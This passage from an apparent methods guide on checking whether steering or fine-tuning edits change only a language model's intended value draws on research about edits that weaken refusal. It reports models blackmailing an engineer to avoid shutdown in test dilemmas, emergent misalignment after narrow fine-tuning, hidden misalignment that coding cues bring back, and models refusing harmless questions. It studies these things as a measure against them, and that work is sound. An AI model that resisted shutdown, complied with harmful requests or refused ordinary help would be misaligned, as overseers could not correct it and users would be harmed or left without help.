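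A trait can pass an equivalence test because the test couldn't have detected a change. If the original model gets the top refusal score on every blatant request for bomb-making instructions, an edit could weaken its restraint considerably without lowering any of those scores. Similarly, if the original model never volunteers a health warning, the test can't detect a drop in its tendency to give them. The company should therefore include borderline prompts on which the original model scores near the middle of the scale.

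Shao and colleagues show that passing an equivalence test can be weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. They reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions of how people would respond in survey experiments. The predicted effect was equivalent to the real one in 58 of 156 comparisons, but in 42 of those 58, a prediction of no effect would also have passed.

The company can check its measures by weakening refusal by slightly more than the margin, for example with an instruction in the prompt. If the refusal score doesn't fall, a pass on that measure doesn't show that refusal is unchanged. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes a similar check, which detected a difference between the main group of variants and a model with another type of routing.

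Unreliable measures can also make a trait look stable. Random noise alone widens the interval, so it usually leads to an inconclusive result rather than a false pass. A score that barely tracks the trait is more dangerous, because its average change may stay near zero whatever the edit does, and adding prompts only makes the false result look more precise. In the study of 67 behaviors, the correlation between the judge's scores and a human rater's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across behaviors. An unchanged score is much weaker evidence of stability at the low end of that range. The correction for unreliability described earlier applies to correlations and can't recover a change that the judge missed.

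Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering often works on average but has little effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts.

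The advice model might refuse more harmless questions about medicines and fewer dangerous ones, leaving its average refusal rate unchanged. The company therefore needs enough prompts in each group to test the groups separately. It could also require that a set share of individual prompts stay within the margin. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* applies this approach to individual differences in trials. Some answers will change because the model samples its words at random, so the company should compare the result with that from two runs of the unedited model.

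Finally, repeated answers to the same prompt can make an interval look much narrower than it is. If the company generates 20 answers to each of 20 prompts, it has 400 answers but only 20 situations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for how much such grouping inflates the variance of an average:

1 + ρ(k - 1)

Here k is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the result is 10.5, so the 400 answers contain about as much information as 38 independent ones. Treating all 400 as independent would make the interval less than a third of its correct width.

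The solution is to average the answers to each prompt first, and then calculate the interval from those averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of fine-tuning, likewise treats each prompt as one unit even when the model answered it 50 times. Extra answers make each prompt's average more precise, but they can't replace new prompts. Slight rewordings can't either, since 214 versions of the letter about design college would mostly show how the model answers that one student.

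## Telling a selective change from a general loosening of behavior

An equivalence test can show whether refusal fell by more than the margin, but not why the self-direction score rose. A model can score higher on many tests of values just by holding back less. If the advice model drops its warnings, a judge may mistake this for respect for the user's autonomy. A judge may also mistake fewer hedges for candor, or fewer refusals for boldness.

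Broad loosening can arise in two ways. The steering direction may itself contain permissiveness, for example because the answers that respected the user's wishes in the contrasting examples also raised fewer objections. Or the edit may damage whatever produces the model's refusals, in which case many other edits of the same size would do so too. Five tests help to tell these apart from a real change in self-direction:

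| Test | Only self-direction rose | The direction contains permissiveness | The edit damaged restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint in unrelated areas | Stays | Falls | Falls |
| Requests where self-direction calls for holding back | More objections | Fewer objections | Fewer objections |
| Agreement with self-direction and with its opposite | One rises, the other falls | Both rise | No clear prediction |
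| Loss of restraint compared with random edits | No loss | Larger | About the same |
| Restraint under the reversed edit | Stays | Rises | Falls again |

An edit can also do all three things at once, so the company should run every test.

### How much restraint steering can remove

Steering can weaken refusal even when its purpose has nothing to do with safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models toward answering in JSON, a format for structured data. Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON answers rose from 61% to 74%, but its compliance with plainly harmful requests also rose, from 0% to 11.5%. When they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, Llama-3-8B's refusals of those requests fell from 2% to zero, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%.

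Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using traits that weren't explicitly about refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. In an extreme case, steering a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters toward self-awareness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. On plain harmful requests, the changes were typically below 15 percentage points, and in this model they averaged 3.3 points across all traits and steering strengths. The changes were much larger on requests designed to get around refusals, where some traits raised compliance by more than 30 points and others lowered it.

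Even steering in random directions can cause some of this damage. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 random directions on 100 harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. The rate also depended on steering strength. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied 18% of the time at the highest strength.

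Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that random directions barely changed their judge's scores. Both results could be right. Korznikov and colleagues used large vectors, which in the test on 100 requests were half to three quarters as long as the model's average activation. Ong and colleagues also averaged scores over 96 mostly harmless prompts, so a loss as large as the one Korznikov and colleagues found could have gone unnoticed. If 4.6% of the answers to the 16 borderline requests fell from 4 to 1, the average would fall by only about 0.02 points.

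### Restraint in unrelated areas

For the first test, the company measures the model's restraint on prompts where self-direction in personal choices shouldn't matter. These could include dangerous requests, users who insist on a false date, questions that the model can't answer without guessing, and requests for a stranger's home address. If the edited model gives in more often on all of these, a change in self-direction can't explain the result. If it gives in more often only on dangerous requests, the loosening is narrow, but the edit still isn't selective.

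Tests of ability cannot replace tests of behavior such as refusal. At the strength that Korznikov and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. A company that tested only its edited model's knowledge would have missed the loss of refusal.

Testing only one kind of dangerous request isn't enough either. With random steering, the same Llama model complied with 13% of requests involving fraud or deception, but only 0.1% of those involving economic harm.

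Plain harmful requests can also be too easy to refuse, so a test that uses only them can miss weakened refusal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to make models refuse fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Some of the edits also aimed to preserve refusal of truly harmful requests, and they tested these with five methods on four models. On plain harmful requests, the safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in nine of the 20 combinations and never fell by more than 0.10. On requests designed to get around refusals, it fell in all 20, by 0.05 to 0.30. For one edit of Llama-8B, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on the plain requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on the harder ones.

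This is another reason to include requests that the unedited model refuses only part of the time.

The areas tested should also be quite different from each other, because side effects can appear in unexpected places. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark run on three models, steering that targeted hallucination (made-up facts) also shifted political views, by as much as 21% to the right or 19% to the left depending on the model. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector built from prompts that differed only in whether a machine or a person would grade the answer. Steering Qwen3.6-27B with this vector affected falsehoods, violent actions and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success).

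A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading if the model no longer writes sensible text. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as harmful only if it was also coherent. As they increased the strength of steering, the share of harmful answers first rose, then fell because the text became incoherent. The company should report coherence alongside refusal so that incoherent answers aren't mistaken for safe behavior.

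### Requests where the value calls for holding back

The most useful prompts are those on which self-direction and permissiveness lead to opposite answers.

Suppose a father asks for help withdrawing his adult daughter's application to design college without telling her. A model that gives more weight to people's own choices should object more often than before, because the choice belongs to the daughter. A model whose behavior has generally loosened should object less often, because it goes along with whoever is asking. The company could write many such requests, such as asking for help with a message meant to frighten a friend out of moving abroad, or with a plan to read a partner's email before a decision about marriage.

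The test works best if the unedited model objects to about half of these requests, so the rate can rise or fall. A rise from 50% to 70% would support the company's claim, while a fall to 30% would count strongly against it, even if the judge's self-direction score on the students' letters rose by 20 points.

The company also has to check why the model objects. The deferential model might have refused the father because secrecy breaks a college's rules. An edit that reduced its respect for rules could then remove that objection without making the model more permissive in general, so the judge should record whether an objection mentions the daughter's right to choose.

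Testing other values requires different prompts. A more candid model should admit more often that it doesn't know something, whereas a model that only hedges less will state a guess as fact. Boldness is harder to test this way because it rarely involves holding back, so developers who edit a model to be bolder will have to rely more on the other four tests.

### Agreement with a value and its opposite

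A loosened model may agree more with almost anything. To check this, the company can have the model rate its agreement with pairs of opposed statements, with each statement in a separate conversation. One statement might be that adults should choose their own careers even if their families object, and the other that they should follow their families' wishes.

Suppose agreement with the first statement rises from 55 to 75 on a 100-point scale. If self-direction increased, agreement with the second should fall, say from 60 to 40. If it rises to 80 instead, the model has become more inclined to agree, but its preference hasn't changed. It still favors the family statement by 5 points, as it did before the edit.

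The ratings must be separate, because a forced choice between the two statements would hide this pattern. The company should also include pairs unrelated to self-direction, because a general tendency to agree would show up there too.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) suggests that such response habits can account for much of an apparent change on a questionnaire. Researchers steered models' descriptions of their own attitude to risk, then removed 12 directions associated with shortcuts in answering. Nearly all of the steering effect disappeared, whereas 99% of it remained when they removed 12 random directions instead. The study doesn't show that the shortcuts amount to saying yes to everything, but it shows that a questionnaire score can change for reasons that have little to do with the trait.

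Agreeing with both statements doesn't prove loosening, because a thoughtful adviser could believe that people should choose for themselves and also give their families' wishes real weight. Endorsing two statements that can't both be right, such as that a student should turn down the accounting place and that she should accept it, is stronger evidence.

### Comparison with random edits

The random control edits already in the company's matrix show how much restraint the model loses from disturbance alone. If the real edit lowers refusal by 15 points and random edits of the same size lower it by 14 on average, the company has no evidence that the real edit's particular direction caused the loss, but the loss still counts against the claim that the edit was selective.

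Random edits have no measurable effect in some experiments and sizable effects in others. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered a Gemma model toward explaining things by analogy. The analogy vector raised a judge's score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at 3.22. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the social events in generated stories, and a single random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

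One random edit can also be very unrepresentative. *GEMS* (2026) tested whether steering made words associated with a viewpoint more likely. The intended vectors did so in about 77% of cases and the random vectors in about 48% on average, but individual random conditions ranged from 10% to 76%. A researcher who compared against only one random vector could therefore have concluded that the intended vectors did nothing special or greatly overestimated their effect, depending on which one they drew.

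*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out another weakness of random vectors. A model's activations occupy only part of the space of possible directions, and a random vector lies mostly outside that part, so the model may respond to it less than to a real edit of the same size. The company can make a stricter control by shuffling the labels in its contrasting examples, so that each group mixes deferential and independent advice, and then building a direction from those groups. This direction, scaled to the same length as the real edit, should lie closer to the activations the model produces.

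This comparison with random edits can identify damage, but it can't rule out that the edit's direction includes permissiveness. An edit along such a direction would reduce refusal far more than random edits do, but so would an edit with a strong and specific effect.

### Reversing the edit

The last test separates a side effect that depends on the edit's direction from one that any disturbance might cause. The company subtracts the steering vector instead of adding it, at the same strength. For a weight edit or a fine-tuned model, it subtracts the change in the weights from the original ones. It then splits the change in each score into two parts:

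part that changes sign = (score at +α - score at -α) / 2

part that does not = (score at +α + score at -α) / 2 - unedited score

Suppose the unedited model refuses 90% of dangerous requests. It refuses 70% with the edit and 74% with the edit reversed. The part of the effect that changes sign when the edit is reversed is (70 - 74) / 2 = -2 points, and the part that stays the same is (70 + 74) / 2 - 90 = -18 points. So 18 of the 20 points lost with the edit don't depend on its direction, and nearly all of the loss is general damage. More self-direction can't explain that damage, because the reversed edit should reduce self-direction, yet it lowers refusal almost as much.

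The target trait should move in opposite directions when the edit is applied and when it is reversed. If self-direction is 50 in the unedited model, 67 with the edit and 35 with the edit reversed, the part of the change that depends on the edit's sign is +16 (half the difference between 67 and 35), and the part common to both signs is +1 (their average minus 50). If self-direction rose under both signs, the increase would probably reflect the loss of restraint.

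*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a similar standard for claims that a direction represents a concept. The direction must raise the target relative to a comparison concept, the comparison concept's direction must do the reverse, and random directions must have neither effect.

Results from Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, show how differently two models can respond. They steered models toward corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table splits their results at a strength of 1.5 for one set of requests designed to get around refusals. The first two columns of numbers are changes in the rate of harmful compliance, in percentage points:

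| Model | Change at +α | Change at -α | Part that changes sign | Part that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +19.6 | -17.1 | +18.35 | +1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +29.9 | +23.6 | +3.15 | +26.75 |

In Qwen, reversing the edit reverses almost all of the change, so the directions themselves seem to encode permissiveness. In Llama, most of the change looks like damage to the model.

Two features of the Llama data weaken that conclusion. First, the unsteered model complied with less than 5% of the requests in every set, so the reversed edit had almost no room to lower the rate. The company would have the same problem if its model refused 98% of requests unedited, 80% with the edit and 100% with the edit reversed. The calculation would give -10 and -8, but the -8 might arise only because the refusal rate can't exceed 100%. Second, the figures average over three traits. If one trait's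 vector raised compliance when added and another's raised it when subtracted, the average would rise in both directions even if neither vector caused general damage. The company should therefore do the calculation separately for each edit, using requests that the unedited model refuses only some of the time.

The result also depends on strength. On the same requests, Llama's compliance rose by less than one point at a strength of 0.5 in either direction, and by about 13 to 14 points at a strength of 1. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. He designed the vector to do this, so ordinary vectors may behave more simply, but it shows that a result at one strength needn't hold at another. The company therefore has to reverse the edit at the strength it plans to use.

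The part that doesn't change sign is also less precise, because it includes the error in the unedited score. If the three scores have equal and independent errors, its standard error is √3 (about 1.7) times that of the other part. Generating extra answers from the unedited model reduces this difference.

An edit whose loss does change sign would pass as undamaged, but it could still make the model more permissive. In the audit by Li and colleagues, steering Qwen models toward self-awareness made them more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests as the strength increased. The company can recognize this case from the first three tests.

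### Whether the loosening belongs to the trait

If an edit loosens the model's behavior, the company might argue that this is part of self-direction, because an adviser that trusts people to run their own lives will refuse them less. The company can test this argument by removing the loosening and checking how much of the intended effect remains.

Li and Kasneci did this for their three traits. They searched for one component of each steering vector whose removal would restore refusal, under two conditions. The model's answers on prompts about the target trait had to stay close to those from the original edit, and refusals of harmless requests weren't to increase. The table shows harmful compliance at a strength of 1, averaged over traits and seven sets of requests, and the share of the intended effect that remained, averaged over both signs:

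| Model | Unedited | Original edit | Corrected edit | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 113% |

The correction also worked on three sets of requests that the researchers hadn't used in the search. A simpler correction, which removed a known refusal direction from the vector, helped much less.

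Removing the loosening mostly did not weaken these traits much, which suggests that it isn't an essential part of them, although about a quarter of the effect disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B under positive steering. Before the company lists a fall in refusal as a consequence of self-direction, it should therefore try to remove the fall and see whether self-direction remains. The evidence covers only three traits, though, and an LLM judge scored the intended effect. Self-direction could be harder to separate from loosening, particularly if the company's rubric gives points for raising fewer objections.

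The corrected edits aren't necessarily selective either. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance fell to 15.7%, almost 9 points below the unedited model, because the search rewarded any increase in refusal of harmful requests, even beyond the original level. Many developers would welcome that, but a company that claims to have changed only self-direction would have to report it as another change. A search for a selective edit should aim for the original refusal rate and penalize departures in either direction. The company should then rerun all five tests, because the corrected vector is a new edit.

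### When more caution passes for benevolence

An edit can also make a model more cautious everywhere, which can look like an increase in benevolence. If a judge rewards avoiding harm, a model that refuses more will score higher, even if it leaves people without help they need.

Researchers noticed this problem in safety training before they noticed it in steering. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models start refusing harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

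Steering can produce the same effect. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), researchers increased the activity of internal features linked to refusal while a Gemma model answered 50 ordinary questions. The model refused eight of them with one set of features and seven with another. It declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor."

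In the audit by Li and colleagues, steering models toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them comply with fewer harmful requests, but it also made the Qwen models refuse harmless requests far more often. A test that equated benevolence with refusing harmful requests would have wrongly scored this edit as an increase in benevolence.

Li and Kasneci also ran their search for safety without either of their conditions for one Llama edit. Harmful compliance ended up slightly below its original level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. With both conditions in place, those refusals fell by 1.8 points.

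The five tests also apply here, with the predictions reversed. The company should measure how often the model refuses harmless questions in unrelated areas, and should also test requests where benevolence calls for prompt, practical help. If a parent writes that a child has just swallowed a dishwasher tablet, a more benevolent model should tell the parent to call poison control at once and explain what to do in the meantime. A model that has only become more cautious may say it can't give medical advice.

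This matters even to a company that wants to change only self-direction, because one of its comparison edits targets benevolence. If that edit only adds caution, it will raise refusal, and the self-direction edit will look unusually permissive by comparison.

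## Edits made by fine-tuning can spread too far or not far enough

An edit can seem to have changed a model's value when it has changed only the model's replies to one kind of letter. This risk is greatest with fine-tuning, because the training examples don't determine how widely the model will apply what it learns from them.

The company could fine-tune its advice model on 2,000 letters from students choosing between design and accounting, with replies that take each student's own wishes seriously. At least three lessons would produce these replies. The model could learn to favor the student's wishes in letters of this kind, to respect people's choices in personal matters generally, or to go along with whatever a user wants. A good fit to the training set therefore doesn't show which one the model learned.

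The company wants the model to respect people's choices in personal matters. If only its replies to design students change, the edit hasn't spread far enough. The company can't call that a change in self-direction, because a trait is a tendency across many prompts. If the model starts going along with everyone, the edit has spread too far.

What a model learns from fine-tuning also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specs. The company therefore can't tell how far its edit will spread just by reading its 2,000 letters.

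### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of training whose effects spread too far. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

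How far a fine-tuning edit spreads depends heavily on the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers in one field at a time. About 4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 35% to 41% after training on medical, legal or security advice.

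The effect may also be less stable than these figures suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and at first found that a few good examples reversed it almost immediately. Differences in the length of the training answers explained most of this quick recovery. After the researchers matched the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The company should check that its new replies aren't systematically longer than the old ones.

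### Why the general solution is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why models don't learn only the narrow task they are trained on. Training a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made it give bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers call this the general solution, and they wanted to compare it with a narrow one, a model that gives bad advice only about medicine.

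Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't produce one. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with much less than that it barely learned to give bad medical advice at all. The researchers therefore penalized changes on other topics directly:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × divergence on other topics

The loss on the medical advice is low when the model assigns high probability to the training answers. The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and it also serves as a locality score. The weight λ sets how much the divergence counts. With this penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

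A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. To learn why, the researchers made three pairs of narrow and general solutions, using a steering vector and two sizes of LoRA, and compared them on two properties.

They measured efficiency by scaling each learned change up and down and recording the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a low loss with a smaller change, and it still had the lower loss when each solution was scaled to its own best size.

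They measured stability by mixing noise into the learned change:

x' = √(1 - ε²) x + εy

Here x is the learned change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the amount of noise. For example, at ε = 0.6 the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. In all three set-ups, the narrow solution's loss rose faster as the noise increased.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA models reverted to the general solution.

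One conjecture is that the narrow solution needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and its loss is very high whenever that check fails. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a general solution gives every token in the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow solution gives 0.6 in 95% of cases, but 0.001 in the 5% where it fails to recognize the question as medical. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but so is its average loss, at 0.83. However, models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the check should rarely fail. Another possible reason is that a language model wrote all the bad advice under one short instruction to be subtly harmful, and learning that instruction may be simpler than learning it with an exception for every other subject.

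Soligo and colleagues say their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't validated them for predicting how a model will generalize. The results also concern misalignment, which seems unusually easy for models to learn. Nobody has shown that self-direction has an equally easy general solution. But if going along with the user is easier to learn than respecting personal choices, the company's training could favor it for the same reasons.

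### What training-time defenses cost

Kaczér and colleagues tested four ways to stop misalignment from spreading during training. One, a penalty on changes in the model's activations, had almost no effect. The table gives results for the other three on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers are for training on bad medical advice, and the last is for a separate, harmless task in which plus and times signs swap meanings.

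| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad medical advice | Incoherent answers to general questions | Correct answers in swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% | 30.0% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| SafeLoRA | 5.8% | 33.1% | 1.4% | 28.6% |
| Mixing in ordinary examples (5%) | 4.4% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 29.4% |

SafeLoRA adjusts the finished weight change so that it stays closer to the direction of the model's original safety training.

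The divergence penalty reduced the spread most, but it also weakened the intended change and kept the model from learning the new arithmetic at all. One likely reason is that Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training data, where the model is supposed to change, whereas Soligo and colleagues applied it only to other topics. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

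Mixing in ordinary examples looks best for a value edit because it left the intended change intact. Its main drawback was incoherence, which rose from 19.4% to 26.1% in the model trained on bad security advice.

Adding ordinary conversations to the fine-tuning data may hide the spread of misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in the training data, the rate rose to 22.3%. Training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary examples also left misalignment that coding cues could trigger.

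They found a similar problem with inoculation prompting, in which developers train the model with a prompt that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable, then remove the prompt after training. The models behaved well without the prompt, but prompts of a similar form brought the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Misalignment was less common, but still occurred, when the model had generated the training answers itself or when the examples included reasoning.

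Some newer defenses aim to improve on these. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mixing in examples of a model's reports about itself worked better for one GPT-4.1 dataset than either ordinary examples or inoculation prompting. The largest mix added 50% more training examples, while inoculation prompting adds none. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes extra training before the risky fine-tuning. One version cut misalignment outside the training domain from 41% to 17%, but also cut it inside the domain from 49% to 21%, a drop of a little under 60% in both cases. The drop inside the domain is welcome when the trained behavior is harmful, but a company that wanted to keep that behavior would have gained no selectivity.

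### Learning less or spreading less

Weaker training can make an edit look more selective just because the model has learned less. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a way to distinguish this from a real reduction in spread. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on sycophantic answers in one domain, varied the training settings, and measured how often the behavior appeared in that domain and in others. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a line:

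Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how fast behavior outside the training domain rises with behavior inside it, and the intercept α sets the height of the line.

With invented values of α = -0.5 and β = 0.6, the predicted rate outside the domain is 54% when the rate inside is 84%, and 31% when the rate inside is 50%. Training for less time lowers both rates along the same line. If the company could reduce the slope, β, to 0.3, the predicted rate outside would fall to 42% when the rate inside is 84%. It would still be 31% when the rate inside is 50%, so a lower slope helps only once the model has learned the behavior well.

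Common settings barely changed the slope. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the choice of LoRA or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the slope for unsafe advice by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers reduced the slope by a median of 0.28. Steering showed no such consistent trend with depth, so the best layer to steer may not be the best layer to train.

Sycophancy spread to other domains, where it was about as common as in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. Going along with the user is close to sycophancy, so if the letters teach the advice model to do that, the change will probably appear well beyond career advice.

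### Training that doesn't carry over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that did not spread far enough. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, but the rate of bad behavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

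Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's results on it, but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. A developer who looked only at the test's dilemmas would have concluded that the model's values had improved, and would also have lost a useful way of detecting the problem.

The researchers got the same test result from a dataset that was much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The dataset had 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, and the model trained on it also did better on the wider audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

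The advice dataset was less like the test, but it also had better answers, because Claude had rewritten each one to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, bad behavior on the dilemmas was 19% instead of about 1%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the change of setting and how much from the quality of the reasoning.

Even a name can affect whether good behavior carries over. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Such effects are hard to foresee. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will affect its models' alignment.

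The system prompt used in training, meaning the standing instructions that come before a conversation, may also affect how far an edit spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained 120 models under different system prompts and tested each one under all the prompts in its set. Behavior learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" carried over widely to the other prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's activations from its default persona, the more the learned behavior tended to be limited to that prompt. If the company trains its model as "a career counselor at a strict school", self-direction may rise only when that prompt is present.

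### Testing at graded distances

A single test set can't detect both failures. Letters like the training examples will show a gain even if the edit is too narrow, and unrelated questions won't show whether the edit reached the other personal choices it was meant to affect. The company should sample prompts at several distances from its training data, plot the changes in self-direction and in non-target traits against distance, and say beforehand where each curve should lie.

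Here are invented results for two fine-tuned models, in points on a 100-point scale. Each group of prompts also contains requests the model should refuse, such as one from a student who wants to forge a counselor's signature. The company predicted that refusal would change by no more than two points at any distance.

| Prompts, from nearest to farthest | Self-direction, predicted | Self-direction, narrow edit | Refusal, narrow edit | Self-direction, broad edit | Refusal, broad edit |
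|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New letters about design and accounting | +15 to +25 | +20 | 0 | +20 | -1 |
| Other career choices | +15 to +25 | +9 | 0 | +20 | -4 |
| Choices about marriage, diet and housing | +10 to +25 | +1 | 0 | +19 | -7 |
| Requests with no personal choice at stake | -2 to +2 | 0 | 0 | +12 | -14 |

Both edits pass on the prompts most like the training letters. The narrow edit no longer raises the self-direction score on prompts about marriage and diet, so its unchanged refusal rate is weak evidence of selectivity. The broad edit has the right effect on all personal choices, but it also raises the score on prompts where nobody is making a personal choice, probably because the judge is rewarding agreement with the user. Its refusal rate also falls further as the prompts become less like the training letters.

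Side effects can also appear only on prompts that resemble the training data, as misalignment did in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. The company therefore has to test refusal and truthfulness on prompts that resemble the training letters as well as on prompts that don't.

Test prompts can also differ from the training data in topic, in form, or in both. A question about making quick money is far from insecure code in topic, but asking for the answer as a Python string brings it close in form. The company should vary topic and form separately. For example, it could put dangerous requests into the format of its student letters, and ask about career choices in a short chat message or under a different system prompt.

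People can sort the prompts by hand, but measuring the model's activations may help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. They also report that the overlap between a model's activations on the training prompts and on the test prompts, measured before fine-tuning, could help explain which answers became misaligned. The company could calculate this overlap before the edit and compare it with its own ordering of the prompts.

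Trial edits can make the predicted curves more precise. The company can train several weaker and stronger versions, fit a line like that of Mukherjee and colleagues for each group of prompts, and use the final model's gain on the student letters to predict its gain elsewhere. In that study, predictions for a model left out of the fit explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice. A line fitted to other companies' models would therefore give only rough predictions, and the company would still need to measure the final edit.

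If the company uses a divergence penalty, it needs to apply the penalty to prompts where the model's answers should stay the same, such as dangerous requests and questions of fact. A penalty on questions about marriage would keep those answers close to the original ones, and so prevent the rise in self-direction that the company wants.

The prompts used in the penalty can't also be the test set. Training has pushed the model to answer them as it did before, so unchanged answers show only that the penalty worked on those prompts. The same applies to ordinary examples that the company mixes into the training data. Rewording the penalized questions doesn't solve the problem, because the new versions are too similar to the originals. The company should therefore keep some whole topics and formats out of training and use them only for the final test.

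Soligo and colleagues found that even finding no misaligned answers on other questions can be misleading. Some of their models trained with a weak penalty passed this test at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. Scaling didn't have this effect on models trained with a stronger penalty. The company can run the same check by multiplying its weight change by 1.5 or 2 and measuring refusal again. It should also repeat the whole test after any further training without the penalty, since such training turned the narrow solutions back into general ones.

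## Which locality scores from knowledge editing hold up

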